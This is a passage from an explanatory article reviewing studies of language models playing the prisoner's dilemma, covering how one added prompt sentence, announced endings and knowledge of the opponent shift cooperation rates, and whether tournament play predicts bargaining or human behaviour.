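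The announced ending may have affected the small models more. GPT-5 Mini's play was close to what backward induction recommends. In *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?*, only GPT-5 Mini clearly adjusted its play to the expected length of the match. It may therefore cooperate much more when the end is unknown. If so, the label "unconditional defector" fits only its play in short games with a known end.

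### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested nine ways of framing the game, each by adding one sentence to the same prompt. The table shows how often each model cooperated across the five situations of a memory-one strategy, with 50 answers per situation. It weights the situations equally, so the figures are not the rates one would see in a match.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
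|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 40% | 71% | 76% |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0% | 5% | 6% | 62% | 40% |
| "Think about winning" | 0% | 4% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| "Play like a pro" | 62% | 47% | 42% | 67% | 40% |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 100% | 81% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
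| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 80% | 96% | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 80% | 99% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| "Be a saint" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt moved Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to near-constant defection, and all three defected in every opening round. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. The added sentence gave the models almost no new information, because the original prompt already defined the reward as the player's total points. The shift is therefore more revealing than defection by a model told to exploit its opponent, which is unsurprising.

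The sentence also reverses the ranking. Claude is the most cooperative of the five models without it and the least cooperative with it.

Tewolde and colleagues gave their models the same goal, but the models cooperated in 77% of rounds when the game was repeated. Cooperating makes sense for a player who wants many points if most opponents return cooperation and the match is likely to continue. One possible explanation is that models without room to reason treat "maximise your own points" as an instruction to be selfish. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, fits that explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons first and it defected.

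The prompt in *The Model's Dilemma* tells models to maximise their points, while Affonso's sets no goal, so the two tournaments measure different things. Affonso planned to test other goals and cover stories but did not run those tests at scale.

*The Model's Dilemma* also includes three versions that present the game as a story. Sales directors divide up a territory, research groups decide whether to collaborate, and YouTube creators decide whether to support one another's channels. These stories can make a model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma, but they also introduce ideas about how colleagues or competitors should behave. A change in cooperation could come from either effect. Comparing several stories with the same payoffs would help separate the two, as would a version with neutral labels.

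### Announced and unknown endings

In the direct matches run by Pal and colleagues, announcing the end changed only GPT-5's last move.

Defecting in the last round has a limited effect on a model's average cooperation rate. Even when Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in round ten, its ten-round average fell by only about 5 points. The announcement could explain a larger gap between tournaments only if it also changed play in earlier rounds.

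Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 77 to 93% of its moves when matches had a stopping probability of 10 or 25%, but in only 28.5% in Affonso's study. Some of the drop comes from less cooperative opponents and from the pooling of ten games. The model also cooperated after only 54% of its opponents' cooperative moves in that study, so its responses had changed too. The study's announced ending is one possible reason.

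The wording of an uncertain ending also matters. According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round when Akata and colleagues told it that the match might end at random, even with a very small probability. Pal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar sentence, and it still opened with cooperation every time.

### What a model knows about its opponent

Most tournament prompts describe the opponent only as "another player" or "another agent", so a model in self-play doesn't know that it is facing a copy of itself. Including this in the prompt could change the result a great deal.

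Kundu and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose a player assigns probability b to its opponent making the same switch it does. With the standard payoffs, switching from mutual cooperation to defection scores 1 point if the opponent also switches and 5 if it doesn't. The expected score is 5 − 4b, compared with 3 for continuing to cooperate, so defection scores higher only if b is below one half. The threshold is also one half with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

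Six of their nine models behaved roughly like this, though they cooperated fully only when the similarity was above one half. GPT-5.4 mini, which never cooperated, tended to treat its opponent's choice as independent of its own.

Small details of the description also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated less when told how the players differed instead of how they were similar. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they generally rated their opponents as very similar and cooperated more consistently.

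Similar choices seem to matter more for cooperation than a shared identity. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other player's choices matched their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves.

Models also cooperate more with opponents that have a good reputation. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, they did so even in the last round, where the opponent's reputation and strategy each had a slightly larger effect than which of the three models was playing.

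Most existing tournaments conceal the opponent's identity, so it is unlikely to explain why their results conflict. But concealing it limits how well the results apply to real use, where an agent may be able to identify which company's model it is dealing with.

### Whether tournament behaviour predicts anything else

Affonso concludes that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are unrelated. When his models played each other in a game where both players demand a share of a fixed sum, their average demands were between 32 and 51% of the sum, regardless of how often they cooperated.

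The evidence for this is thin. The models that cooperated about 70% of the time never played other models, so they can't be included in that comparison. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may demand less. He publishes no correlation between the two measures. With 16 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.50 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed.

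Some models behave differently in other researchers' bargaining experiments. GPT-4o Mini was the most cooperative of OpenAI's small models in Affonso's study, but it was an aggressive buyer in the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). It left sellers with $1,699 of the gains from trade, while GPT-5.2 left them with $2,823. GPT-4o Mini also failed to reach a deal more often.

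When matches were very short, Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a whole population by defecting. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), it settled quickly and captured less of the gains. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller, opening at about three times its costs, while the other models opened at about twice theirs.

Despite these results, a tournament might still predict whether a model keeps an agreement it could profitably break, which is closer than bargaining to what the game measures. Bargaining rewards patience and a good sense of what the other side will accept, and the prisoner's dilemma tests neither.

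Tournament play also doesn't reliably match human play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares five small open models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed (50%) than with a fixed partner (28%).

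The comparison is imperfect because the prompt told the models they were human decision-makers with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and an agent without memory played the changing partners. The six larger models tested by Tewolde and colleagues did cooperate less when partners changed, as people do. Poor imitation of people may therefore be a weakness of these small models rather than of language models in general.

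Researchers also disagree about how much instructions matter outside the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a small market in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. Anthropic then re-ran the market many times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the framing experiment by Pal and colleagues, a single sentence often mattered more than the model. Some of those sentences were extreme, such as "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", and an agent trading books has much more information to act on than one given only a table of payoffs.

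Even consistent cooperation would not reveal a model's motives. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) considers an experiment in which models give up credits so that other models earn more. They might value the others' gains, expect something in return or misunderstand the experiment. One proposed remedy is to reward models with tasks they seem to prefer, since these are less likely than money to be useful for something else. The motive matters for predicting a model's behaviour in new situations, because a model that cooperates only to gain something later should stop when it has nothing to gain.

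Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) briefly describes a Yale study of negotiations among five leading models that could provide a better test, but it doesn't name the models or the winner. Even with 15,000 negotiations, five models are too few to establish most relationships. Even if all five also played in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, the correlation between their cooperation rates and bargaining results would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.
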